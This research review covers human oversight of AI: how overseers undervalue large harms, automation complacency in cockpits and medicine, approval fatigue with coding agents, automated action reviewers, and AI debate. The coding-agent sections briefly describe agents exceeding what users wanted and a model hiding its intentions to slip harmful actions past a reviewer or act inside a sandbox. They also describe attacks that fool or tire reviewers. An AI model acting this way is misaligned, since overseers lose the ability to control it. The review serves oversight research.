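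A related claim, that people give more to one identified victim than to many anonymous ones, has become less certain. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people donated more after reading about one hungry girl, shown with her name and picture, than after reading statistics about hunger. Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with a much larger sample and did not find the effect. The failed replication doesn't undermine the results about large numbers, but it is a reason to doubt that showing a reviewer a photograph of one claimant would affect their judgment much.

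### A hypothetical nuclear strike on Iran

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested people's restraint about using nuclear weapons, Anders' subject. For their 2017 paper *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, they asked Americans to imagine a ground war against Iran that would kill another 20,000 American soldiers. The United States could instead end the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million.

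According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 55.6% preferred the strike that killed 100,000 to continuing the war, and 47.7% preferred the one that killed 2 million. In both cases, just over 59% said they would support a president who had ordered the strike. A twentyfold increase in deaths therefore slightly reduced people's own preference for the strike but not their willingness to go along with somebody else's decision. Their willingness to go along may be more relevant to a reviewer who confirms what an AI agent or a manager has already proposed.

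*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) repeats the experiment with 2,957 American adults and also varies how many soldiers are at risk. The shares below are calculated from the counts in its supplement. Each share is based on about 200 people, so a gap of less than about 10 percentage points between the two columns could be due to chance.

| American soldiers expected to die if the war continues | Prefer a strike that kills 100,000 civilians | Prefer a strike that kills 2 million civilians |
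|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Another 1.9 million civilian deaths made no visible difference when few soldiers were at risk, but they did when 20,000 or 40,000 were. The comments suggest that some participants were comparing the number of civilian deaths with the number of soldiers at risk. One thought it was acceptable to kill 100,000 foreigners to save 40,000 Americans, but not 2 million. This reasoning took the numbers into account, but in a strange way, because it made 100,000 deaths look reasonable.

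Percentages like these only count how many people reject each strike. Someone who thinks any nuclear attack on a city is a crime will reject both, however well they understand the difference between them. About 70% of all the preferences in the 2026 experiment were for continuing the ground war. Participants also rated how strongly they felt. With 100 soldiers at risk, 48.8% strongly preferred the war to the smaller strike and 49.5% strongly preferred it to the larger one. But "strongly" was the top of the scale, so someone appalled by 100,000 deaths could not express being more appalled by 2 million.

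Some participants may have wanted the Iranians to suffer. War on the Rocks quotes people in Sagan and Valentino's study who justified the killing with hatred of Iranians or Muslims. The 2026 experiment measured eight attitudes, many of them punitive, such as support for the death penalty. Among people who held at least five of them, more than 40% were willing to kill 100,000 or even 2 million civilians to save 100 soldiers. Among people who held none or one, the share was 1 in 69 for the smaller strike and 5 in 66 for the larger. A limit that everyone shares cannot explain a difference that large. Anders' account leaves out the possibility that people imagine the harm well enough and approve of it.

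Later in the survey, everyone chose again, this time from the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, support for it fell from 27.6% to 5.1%. But total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40.0%, because 169 people who had preferred the ground war now chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. One of them described it as "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had first seen the smaller strike, total support hardly changed (31.6% and 32.2%).

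A side-by-side comparison makes people notice the difference between two large numbers, but it can also make the smaller one look harmless. An overseer who compares a risky AI system with a riskier one could easily make the same mistake. Letting the overseer reject both systems may not prevent it, since the ground war was an option throughout.

### Officials who judge programmes for a living

Students and survey panels have little practice at such decisions and nothing at stake. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) tested 191 employees of 22 US government agencies. Most were senior, and their work involved evidence about public programmes. These employees are probably the closest match in this literature to the people who would approve an AI system.

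Each official read about six invented programmes, such as one that provides care to people with Alzheimer's disease. Three highlighted facts determined a programme's impact: how many people it reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the measured result was the one that mattered or only a step towards it. For example, a programme might reach a million people and get an extra 10% of them to click on an advertisement. If 1 in 100 of those extra clicks leads someone to join a health group for a year, the programme's impact is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1,000 person-years. The officials chose the highest cost at which they would fund each programme from a list of amounts between less than $1,000 and $1 billion. The most effective versions had 1,000 times the impact of the least effective ones.

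Toma and Bell measured sensitivity as an elasticity, which plays the same role as the exponent in Stevens' power law. With an elasticity of 1, officials would value a programme with 1,000 times the impact 1,000 times as much. Their elasticity was 0.33, so they valued it only about 10 times as much. They were most sensitive to how long the effects lasted (0.58) and less sensitive to the number of people reached (0.24). At 0.24, officials value a programme that reaches 1,000 times as many people only about five times as much.

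The officials may have had reasons for this, since a new programme can help a career or please a minister however many people it reaches, and a department's budget is limited. Toma and Bell therefore tested two decision aids that made the comparison easier. If the officials' answers had only reflected what they wanted, the aids should not have changed them.

One aid showed two versions of the same programme side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible price into a yearly cost per person helped, which the officials could have worked out from the facts they already had. Side-by-side presentation raised the elasticity by 0.26, to about 0.59, and the calculator raised it by 0.20, to about 0.53. At these elasticities, a programme with 1,000 times the impact would be worth about 60 times as much with side-by-side presentation and 40 times as much with the calculator,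 instead of 10 times as much without either aid. At least part of the insensitivity therefore came from difficulty turning facts into a value. The journal version, Toma and Bell (2024), also concludes that decision aids make people more responsive.

The aids worked mainly by lowering the value that officials gave to weak programmes. Seeing versions side by side helped officials tell the best version from a worse one, but they still gave similar values to versions with a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of the best version's impact. Officials who had used an aid were no more sensitive to impact when they next judged a programme without it. If the same is true of people who oversee AI, a training course on large numbers would be less useful than a screen that shows the comparison every time.

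Officials also differed greatly from one another. The most sensitive quarter gave values roughly proportional to impact, while the least sensitive quarter barely raised their values when a programme's impact was 1,000 times larger. Officials who judged programmes from their own policy area did better. Spending longer on the answers made no detectable difference, and general experience with evidence and evaluation had at most a small effect.

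These results are hard to reconcile with Anders' claim that everyone is equally incompetent. He could reply that the most sensitive officials were only calculating, and felt no more than the others. That may well be true, but it would mean that people can make good judgments about large numbers without the feeling, at least when deciding how much to spend.

A representative sample of 500 Americans had an elasticity of 0.21. This is lower than the officials' 0.33, but the difference could be due to chance, which counts against Hausman's hope that experts would do much better. When these participants used both aids together, their elasticity rose to about 0.60. In this group, people who were better with numbers were more sensitive to impact.

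Only 13% of the officials who received an invitation completed the survey, and the programmes were hypothetical. Real funding decisions can take months and involve colleagues, who might catch an obvious mistake. But the survey put the relevant facts in three bullet points, and an official who has to find them in a 200-page report might do worse. A more important limitation here is that the officials judged benefits rather than harms. They might not treat a thousandfold increase in harm the same way.

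It is also unclear how permanent such insensitivity is. The British Academy describes a model in which people judge a death toll by comparing it with the tolls they are used to. Most events kill few people and only a few kill many, so people can tell small tolls apart but struggle to do the same with large ones. The model predicts that sensitivity will differ between countries that are used to mass deaths and those that aren't. If that is right, part of what Anders took for a limit of the human mind results from people's experience.

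There is no obvious reason why an AI judge would avoid this problem. If the people whose preferences train a reward model treat 2,000 injuries as slightly worse than 20, the model will presumably learn to do the same and then apply that judgment to far more cases than any official could. Developers could test for this by giving a model Toma and Bell's programmes and varying only the numbers.

### When benefits are counted and harms are felt

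Suppose that how bad a harm feels to an overseer grows as *N*^0.3, where *N* is the number of people harmed. This exponent is close to the ones for war deaths and for the officials. A harm to 1,000 times as many people would then feel about 8 times as bad, because 1,000^0.3 is roughly 7.9. For the benefits office, 2,000 wrong refusals would feel about 4 times as bad as 20, although there are 100 times as many.

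This alone doesn't lead to wrong decisions. The reviewer who compares the agent's 2,000 wrong refusals with the caseworkers' 6,000 will still prefer the smaller number, although the difference will feel smaller than it is. Decisions can go wrong when the overseer weighs the harm against something else.

Take a system that gives each of its users a benefit worth 1 unit and does each of them 100 units of harm. It is a terrible system however many people use it. But suppose the overseer counts the benefits in full, as *N*, and feels the harms as 100 × *N*^0.3:

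- For 100 users, the benefits are 100 and the felt harm is about 398. The overseer rejects the system.
- For 1,000 users, the benefits are 1,000 and the felt harm is about 794. The overseer approves it.
- For a million users, the benefits are 1 million and the felt harm is about 6,300, while the true harm is 100 million.

The decision changes where *N* = 100 × *N*^0.3, which gives *N*^0.7 = 100, so *N* is about 720. The overseer blocks the system below that number to protect people, but approves the same system above it because it is bigger.

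This supports Anders' maxim that the hindrance shrinks as the deed grows, but it assumes that the overseer counts the benefits in full. If the overseer compresses harms and benefits equally, they compare *N*^0.3 with 100 × *N*^0.3 and reject the system at every size. Limited feeling therefore produces the reversal only if the overseer also measures the benefits on a scale that grows faster.

Companies and government offices seem quite likely to measure benefits more precisely than harm to strangers. Revenue, hours saved and cases closed are reported as totals, while harm to strangers often shows up as a few complaints and a vague sense of unease. The Iran experiment may show a similar imbalance. Support for a strike rose steadily with the number of American soldiers it would save, but responded to the number of Iranians it would kill only when many soldiers were at risk.

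But people can also undervalue large benefits, as Toma and Bell's officials did. A regulator might have an exact count of the people a system has injured but only a general impression that it helps everyone else. If the numbers above were reversed, so that each user gained 100 units and lost 1, this regulator would approve the system for 100 people but reject it for more than about 720. Anders's argument concerns people who approve too much and gives no reason to expect the opposite mistake.

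Decision aids change the number of users at which the mistake begins. With benefits counted in full and an exponent of 0.33 for harms, it begins at about 970 users. If side-by-side presentation raised that exponent to 0.59, it would begin at about 75,000. That would improve decisions about a system used by one town, but not about a product with a hundred million users.

Equal compression still leaves another mistake. The benefits office forecasts that the agent would wrongly refuse 2,000 people in the good case and 20,000 in the bad case, while caseworkers would wrongly refuse 6,000. A reviewer who goes by the expected number should reject the agent once the chance of the bad case exceeds about 22%. If the reviewer instead goes by how each outcome would feel, the three numbers become roughly 9.8, 19.5 and 13.6. The bad case then feels only twice as bad as the good one, and the reviewer will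 accept a chance of up to 39%.

Both options here involve the same kind of harm, so the reviewer has no separate benefits to overcount. The error comes entirely from treating 20,000 as less than ten times as bad as 2,000. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built a curve of this shape into prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk, and it makes people too willing to gamble when all the options are losses. This may be the more serious problem for AI systems that usually work but could occasionally cause very large failures, since the overseer would underrate the outcome that matters most.

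If felt harm grows as *N*^0.3, Anders' second premise, that restraint weakens as the deed grows, holds only for restraint per victim. Total restraint keeps increasing. A thousand victims hold people back about 8 times as strongly as one, so restraint per victim falls to less than 1% of what it is for a single victim.

Some psychologists think that total concern can also fall, which would support Anders' maxim more directly. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) says that a life loses value when it is one of many in danger, and that the total value may even go down. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that compassion levels off quickly as the number of victims rises, and sometimes decreases. But the studies with the largest numbers don't show a clear decline. Responses to the bird survey were flat, the officials' valuations rose slowly, and support for the strike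 that killed 2 million people was never clearly higher than for the one that killed 100,000.

The claim that restraint grows too slowly with the size of the harm is weaker than Anders' claim, but better supported. It also suggests putting harms and benefits on the same scale before anyone decides, a remedy he would have disliked. The office could settle in advance how many hours of saved work would justify one wrong refusal, if any number would, and use the spreadsheet to calculate the totals for both. Showing the reviewer the totals and leaving the decision to them would probably not be enough, because Toma and Bell's officials adjusted only partly for scale even when they saw the cost per person.

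## Do people keep checking a system that is usually right?

An overseer can only weigh the harms they notice, and people tend to check an automated system less closely when it has usually been right. Psychologists call this automation complacency. Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In the benefits office, a caseworker who confirms a refusal without opening the file is complacent. If the caseworker opens the file, sees that the March payment covered three months, and still confirms the refusal because the agent is usually right, that is automation bias.

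Even diligent people can become complacent, because they usually have several things to do at once and give their attention to whatever seems to need it. Someone who checks an agent that is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 will almost always find nothing wrong, while an unanswered email clearly needs a reply. When they skip a check, usually nothing bad happens, which makes it easier to skip the next one.

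Skipping checks can be sensible. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. Someone who never misses a harmful action then spends about 83 hours checking for each one they find. If the damage takes a day to repair, they would save time by skipping the checks and repairing it. For this reason, the psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less often than an ideal monitor would. But the result depends on whose losses you count. A programmer who risks their own files can reasonably accept a day of repairs, but a caseworker who skips a file saves their own time while the claimant bears the harm of any mistake.

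### Experiments in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to notice themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

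After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed than those whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were poor throughout, so complacency may depend on how predictable a machine seems as well as on how good it is.

When the participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected them very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They were clearly able to see the failures, but missed them when other tasks competed for their attention. A programmer who supervises an agent while doing other work is in a similar situation. The strong results from participants who only watched are less reassuring about an inspector in the sixth hour of a shift, since the sessions lasted only half an hour.

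Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They found that automation bias also affects both groups, whether people work alone or in teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. These findings are discouraging for the AI Act, which relies partly on making overseers aware of the bias.

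In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation was correlated with better performance while the automation worked (0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). It was also correlated with a poorer understanding of what was going on (−0.29). The harm seemed most likely once a system went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. A program that recommends refusing a claim would therefore be riskier than one that only points out a rise in the claimant's income.

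The evidence for the harm is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. The researchers tested only for an effect in the direction they expected. A test that allowed for either direction would have given a *p*-value of about 0.06 for the breakdown result, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments can measure automation bias directly, because researchers can plant errors in cases where they know the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. They made the first 10 suggestions correct, so that it would seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

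| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The differences somewhat overstate the harm from bad advice, because good advice probably raised the figures in the middle column. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also presumably far higher than a hospital would tolerate.

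*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their average score for diagnostic reasoning was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't stop the errors from lowering their scores.

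*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 questions each. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

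In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the assistant, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one source supported it, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the second group of questions may have been harder. But these physicians looked at the evidence and it seemed to support the wrong answer, so they were not complacent in the usual sense.

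The counts also imply that the assistant was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored higher on average if they had always copied it. Average accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of an overseer, because someone who agrees with everything may score very well and still be useless on the rare occasions when a check is needed.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial in lung pathology. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. This is good for patients, but the rate is low partly because the model was wrong in only 120 observations. Under the study's strict definition, pathologists adopted the model's error in 12 of those 120, or 10%. That is still much better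 than the radiologists did, so people don't always defer to a machine that is usually right.

### How often people approve what a coding agent asks

Coding agents provide the largest body of evidence from ordinary use. These agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

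An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that users reject, but people can reject a plan for many reasons, including that it solves the wrong problem.

Many users find ways to avoid the approval prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that, in practice, let it run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI staff, describes similar habits at the company. One employee had set up a rule that always allowed the agent to start another agent with no restrictions.

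Refusing an agent's request can also create more work. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path after a refusal, and that path may need approval too. The software practitioners it describes said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. People treated phone permission screens similarly long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites earlier research finding that few users read or understood those screens.

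Experienced users may be replacing one form of checking with another. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any prompts in about 20% of sessions. Among users with roughly 750 sessions of experience, this rose to over 40%, but they also interrupted the agent 9% of the time, up from 5%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes this to mean that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. That is possible, though a higher rate of interruptions doesn't show that users interrupt at the right moments.

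Anthropic also tested directly whether people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

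The decline fits approval fatigue, but even at the beginning about five in six dangerous commands got through. The testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or they may not have understood the commands. They may also not have cared much, since they had nothing at stake in a test environment. A programmer with access to their employer's customer database would probably check the commands more carefully, though it is hard to say by how much.

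### Letting another machine do the checking

AI companies have responded mainly by asking people for approval less often. One method is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, and to ask only when it tries to access something outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that this reduced prompts by 84%.

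The other method is to have a second AI model review the requests. OpenAI introduced this as Auto-review in April 2026. In an illustration from its internal use, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The second model reviews the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. So the user sees 3 requests instead of 720.

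Anthropic made a similar "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026. Gomes and McPeak, the developers of the coding tool Cursor, give the same reason for their version, which is that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, or 89%. The human testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. So a person who rechecked everything that auto mode let through would have caught very few more, at least with the attention these testers paid. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and another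 AI model graded the harm.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, because it sells the product and says that its business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Its earlier tests were less favourable to the automated reviewer, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that someone who carefully reads every prompt might be worse off with auto mode, and it still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

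In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might permanently overwrite the change's history. The user can judge better than any classifier whether they wanted that. It may therefore work better to let a machine find the dangerous actions and ask the user only whether they meant to allow each one.

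The reviewing model also never sees the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes them so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The same precaution might be worth testing on people, since the dermatologists trusted wrong answers more when the sources seemed to support them.

If an automated reviewer approves a harmful action, no person sees the request. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that the reviewer offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

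### When a more reliable system lets more harm through

Complacency reduces safety only if the overseer's reduced attention lets through more harmful actions than the system's improved reliability prevents. Suppose an overseer must approve each of an agent's 100,000 actions. If a share *p* of the actions is harmful and the overseer catches a share *d* of those, then 100,000 × *p* × (1 − *d*) harmful actions get through.

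Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and an alert overseer catches 80% of the harmful ones. Of the 100 harmful actions, 20 get through. If a better agent takes the same number of actions and only 1 in 10,000 is harmful, but the overseer has relaxed and catches just 30%, then 7 of the 10 harmful actions get through. Fewer harmful actions get through even though the overseer has become much worse at catching them. The total harm would be greater than before only if each missed action did more than about three times as much harm (20 ÷ 7 is roughly 2.9).

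The damage complacency can do is also limited. An overseer who misses 20% of harmful actions at first can at worst come to miss all of them, five times as many. If the system becomes more than five times as reliable, fewer harmful actions get through even if the overseer stops looking. The threshold is higher for a better overseer. If they miss only 2% at first, the system has to become 50 times as reliable to make up for a complete loss of attention.

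The remaining errors could plausibly be three times as harmful. Developers probably fix the frequent and obvious errors first, which leaves the ones nobody recognises as errors. People also give a reliable agent more important work. Someone who let an unreliable agent change a test copy of a database may let its more reliable successor change the real one. Attackers can also make things worse. The Singapore Consensus mentions that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers out, so that a harmful request arrives after they have stopped reading.

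The amount of work may also grow. If the benefits office gives the better agent three times as many decisions, 21 harmful ones get through, and the advantage disappears even though no single error is worse.

With detection rates like those in Anthropic's experiment, the human overseer hardly affects the result. A person who catches 13.6% of harmful actions lets through about 86 of the unreliable agent's 100 and between 8 and 9 of the better agent's 10. An automated reviewer that catches 89% lets through about 11 of the 100 and 1 of the 10. When people catch so few harmful actions to begin with, losing concentration makes little difference.

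### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to save the overseer's attention for the requests that need it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that asks the user about five actions with one that asks about hundreds. It argues that the second can be less safe because the user may be approving everything by the time a harmful request comes. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful. If a program shows the user all 10,000 and the user catches 30% of the harmful ones, they stop 3. If another program shows only the 500 most suspicious actions, it might miss 2 of the harmful ones, but a user who catches 80% of the other 8 stops about 6. These rates are invented, but showing fewer actions is safer whenever attention falls steeply enough with the number of requests to outweigh the harmful actions the program misses.

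In the cockpit experiment, people noticed more failures when the system's reliability kept changing, so varying reliability might help. No one would sell an AI agent made deliberately less reliable, but an organisation can get a similar effect by planting errors in the agent's work. In an experiment published in 2005 by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people searching images, as baggage screeners do, missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. In 2007 Wolfe's team reported that several attempts to correct this had failed, but that people missed fewer targets when the search was interrupted by short periods of practice in which targets were common and people immediately learned whether they had been right.

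The benefits office could copy this. Every hour, a caseworker would judge 10 old refusals, about half of them wrong, and see the correct answer after each one. That may work better than planting a few errors throughout the day. But a knife in a suitcase is easier to spot than a misapplied rule in a claim, and the experiments don't show that the effect would extend to checking claims.

People also resist bad advice better if they have to think before they see it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Deciding first is also not always enough. The dermatologists had written down their own answers and still abandoned 15 of 23 correct ones when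 a source seemed to support the assistant. With coding agents, users would have to work out each command themselves, which is the effort they use an agent to avoid.

Telling people they will have to answer for their decisions seems to help in some cases. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that participants made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. In an earlier study of professional pilots, holding them accountable made no difference, but pilots who *felt* accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable makes pilots careful, since careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

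In a more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also received two kinds of warning. They saw how accurate the model had been in a benchmark test, and a traffic light beside each recommendation whose colour showed the average rating it got from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

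The trial can't separate the effects of the two warnings, but the traffic light has the advantage of showing doctors which recommendations to doubt, whereas a general warning applies equally to all of them. Its weakness is that the light will be green if all the models make the same mistake, and a doctor who had noticed something odd may then let it go.

### Is this Anders' gap?

Most of this evidence has little to do with the limits of imagination. The participants in the cockpit experiment missed malfunctions in a simulated aircraft, where nobody was in danger. Programmers click through prompts for actions that could destroy their own files, though they can easily picture that loss. Radiologists know well what a missed tumour means. If people became complacent because they couldn't picture the consequences, complacency should be rare in cases like these.

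Anders' view also makes it hard to explain why complacency comes and goes. People detected the malfunctions very well once they had no other tasks, although their imagination had not changed. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% to 5% within a session, and their moral capacities are unlikely to have shrunk that quickly. An automated classifier, which presumably felt nothing about the same commands, caught 89% of them.

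Anders could still say that imagination affects how hard people try. The pilots who felt accountable checked more. In a radiology study that Yehonatan Turner presented at a conference in 2008, fifteen radiologists examined scans with a photograph of the patient attached, and said the photograph made them feel more empathy. Three months later, they looked again at 81 scans in which they had reported an unexpected finding, this time without the photograph, and failed to report about 80% of those findings.

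This result supports Anders only if the photographs caused it, and the study's design makes that doubtful. Turner chose scans in which the radiologists had found something the first time. Anyone who notices minor findings only some of the time will do worse on a second look at these scans, with or without a photograph. A fair test would attach photographs to a random half of the files. The benefits office could run one cheaply by planting the same errors in both halves.

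Showing an overseer the harmful action they approved and asking what it does may be enough to find out which problem they have. An overseer who sees the danger at once had stopped checking, while one who still doesn't see it lacked the knowledge to predict the effect. Anders' account fits best if the overseer says they had read and understood the request but it hadn't seemed to matter.

Permission prompts return human judgment to every step of the chain that Anders described, but users approved nearly everything or turned the prompts off. Overseers will probably apply their conscience only if they are asked to make fewer decisions, each large enough to think about.

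## Can AI debaters and critics help a weaker judge?

Giving overseers fewer and larger decisions helps only if they can judge those decisions well. Scalable oversight researchers hope AI assistance can make up for what a judge lacks, and they have been testing this since 2022, with mixed results.

In the first experiments, short debates about a reading passage did not make people more accurate. Julian Michael and his colleagues had more success in 2023 with human debaters who could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many errors in the human consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and his colleagues found that debates between AI models helped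 both human and AI judges, again with a text hidden from the judge. But when Zachary Kenton and others tested tasks that year in which nothing was hidden, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question on their own.

Some of the early gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. An overseer of a very capable system may have all the documents and still not understand them, so the experiments without hidden texts are more relevant.

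### Human judges and ten technical topics

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people they recruited online. The team wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, for each of ten technical topics, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. One pair consisted of the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the false statement that the government had paid for exploratory research into such flights and then lost interest.

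Each person chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words, and the person chose again. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended one statement, which was false half the time, and the person could question the copy.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
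| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but random guessing between two statements is right half the time. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The group had also started unusually low, so some of the improvement may be due to bad luck in the first round.

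Adding the people who read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone gives a steadier estimate. In the combined group, 157 of 324 people were right before the debate and 190 were right after it, a rise from 48% to 59%. This is clearly better than chance, but still a weak basis for approving anything important. The comparison with consultancy is less certain, because in groups this small the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance.

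Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned something more general about the topic. After a debate about the 1970s ban, for example, a judge might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges answered 58.4% of these related questions correctly, which was not significantly above chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues interpret the closeness of this result to 57.6% as a sign of transfer, but their data are also compatible with no transfer.

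The weighted vote did best. Carro and colleagues calculated it afterwards by grouping judgments that people had made separately and giving more weight to the confident ones. This probably worked because people's confidence after a debate was some guide to whether they were right. Judgments with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. Discussion brought no improvement beyond that from the debate, so an office with several reviewers might do better to collect their verdicts separately than to have them meet.

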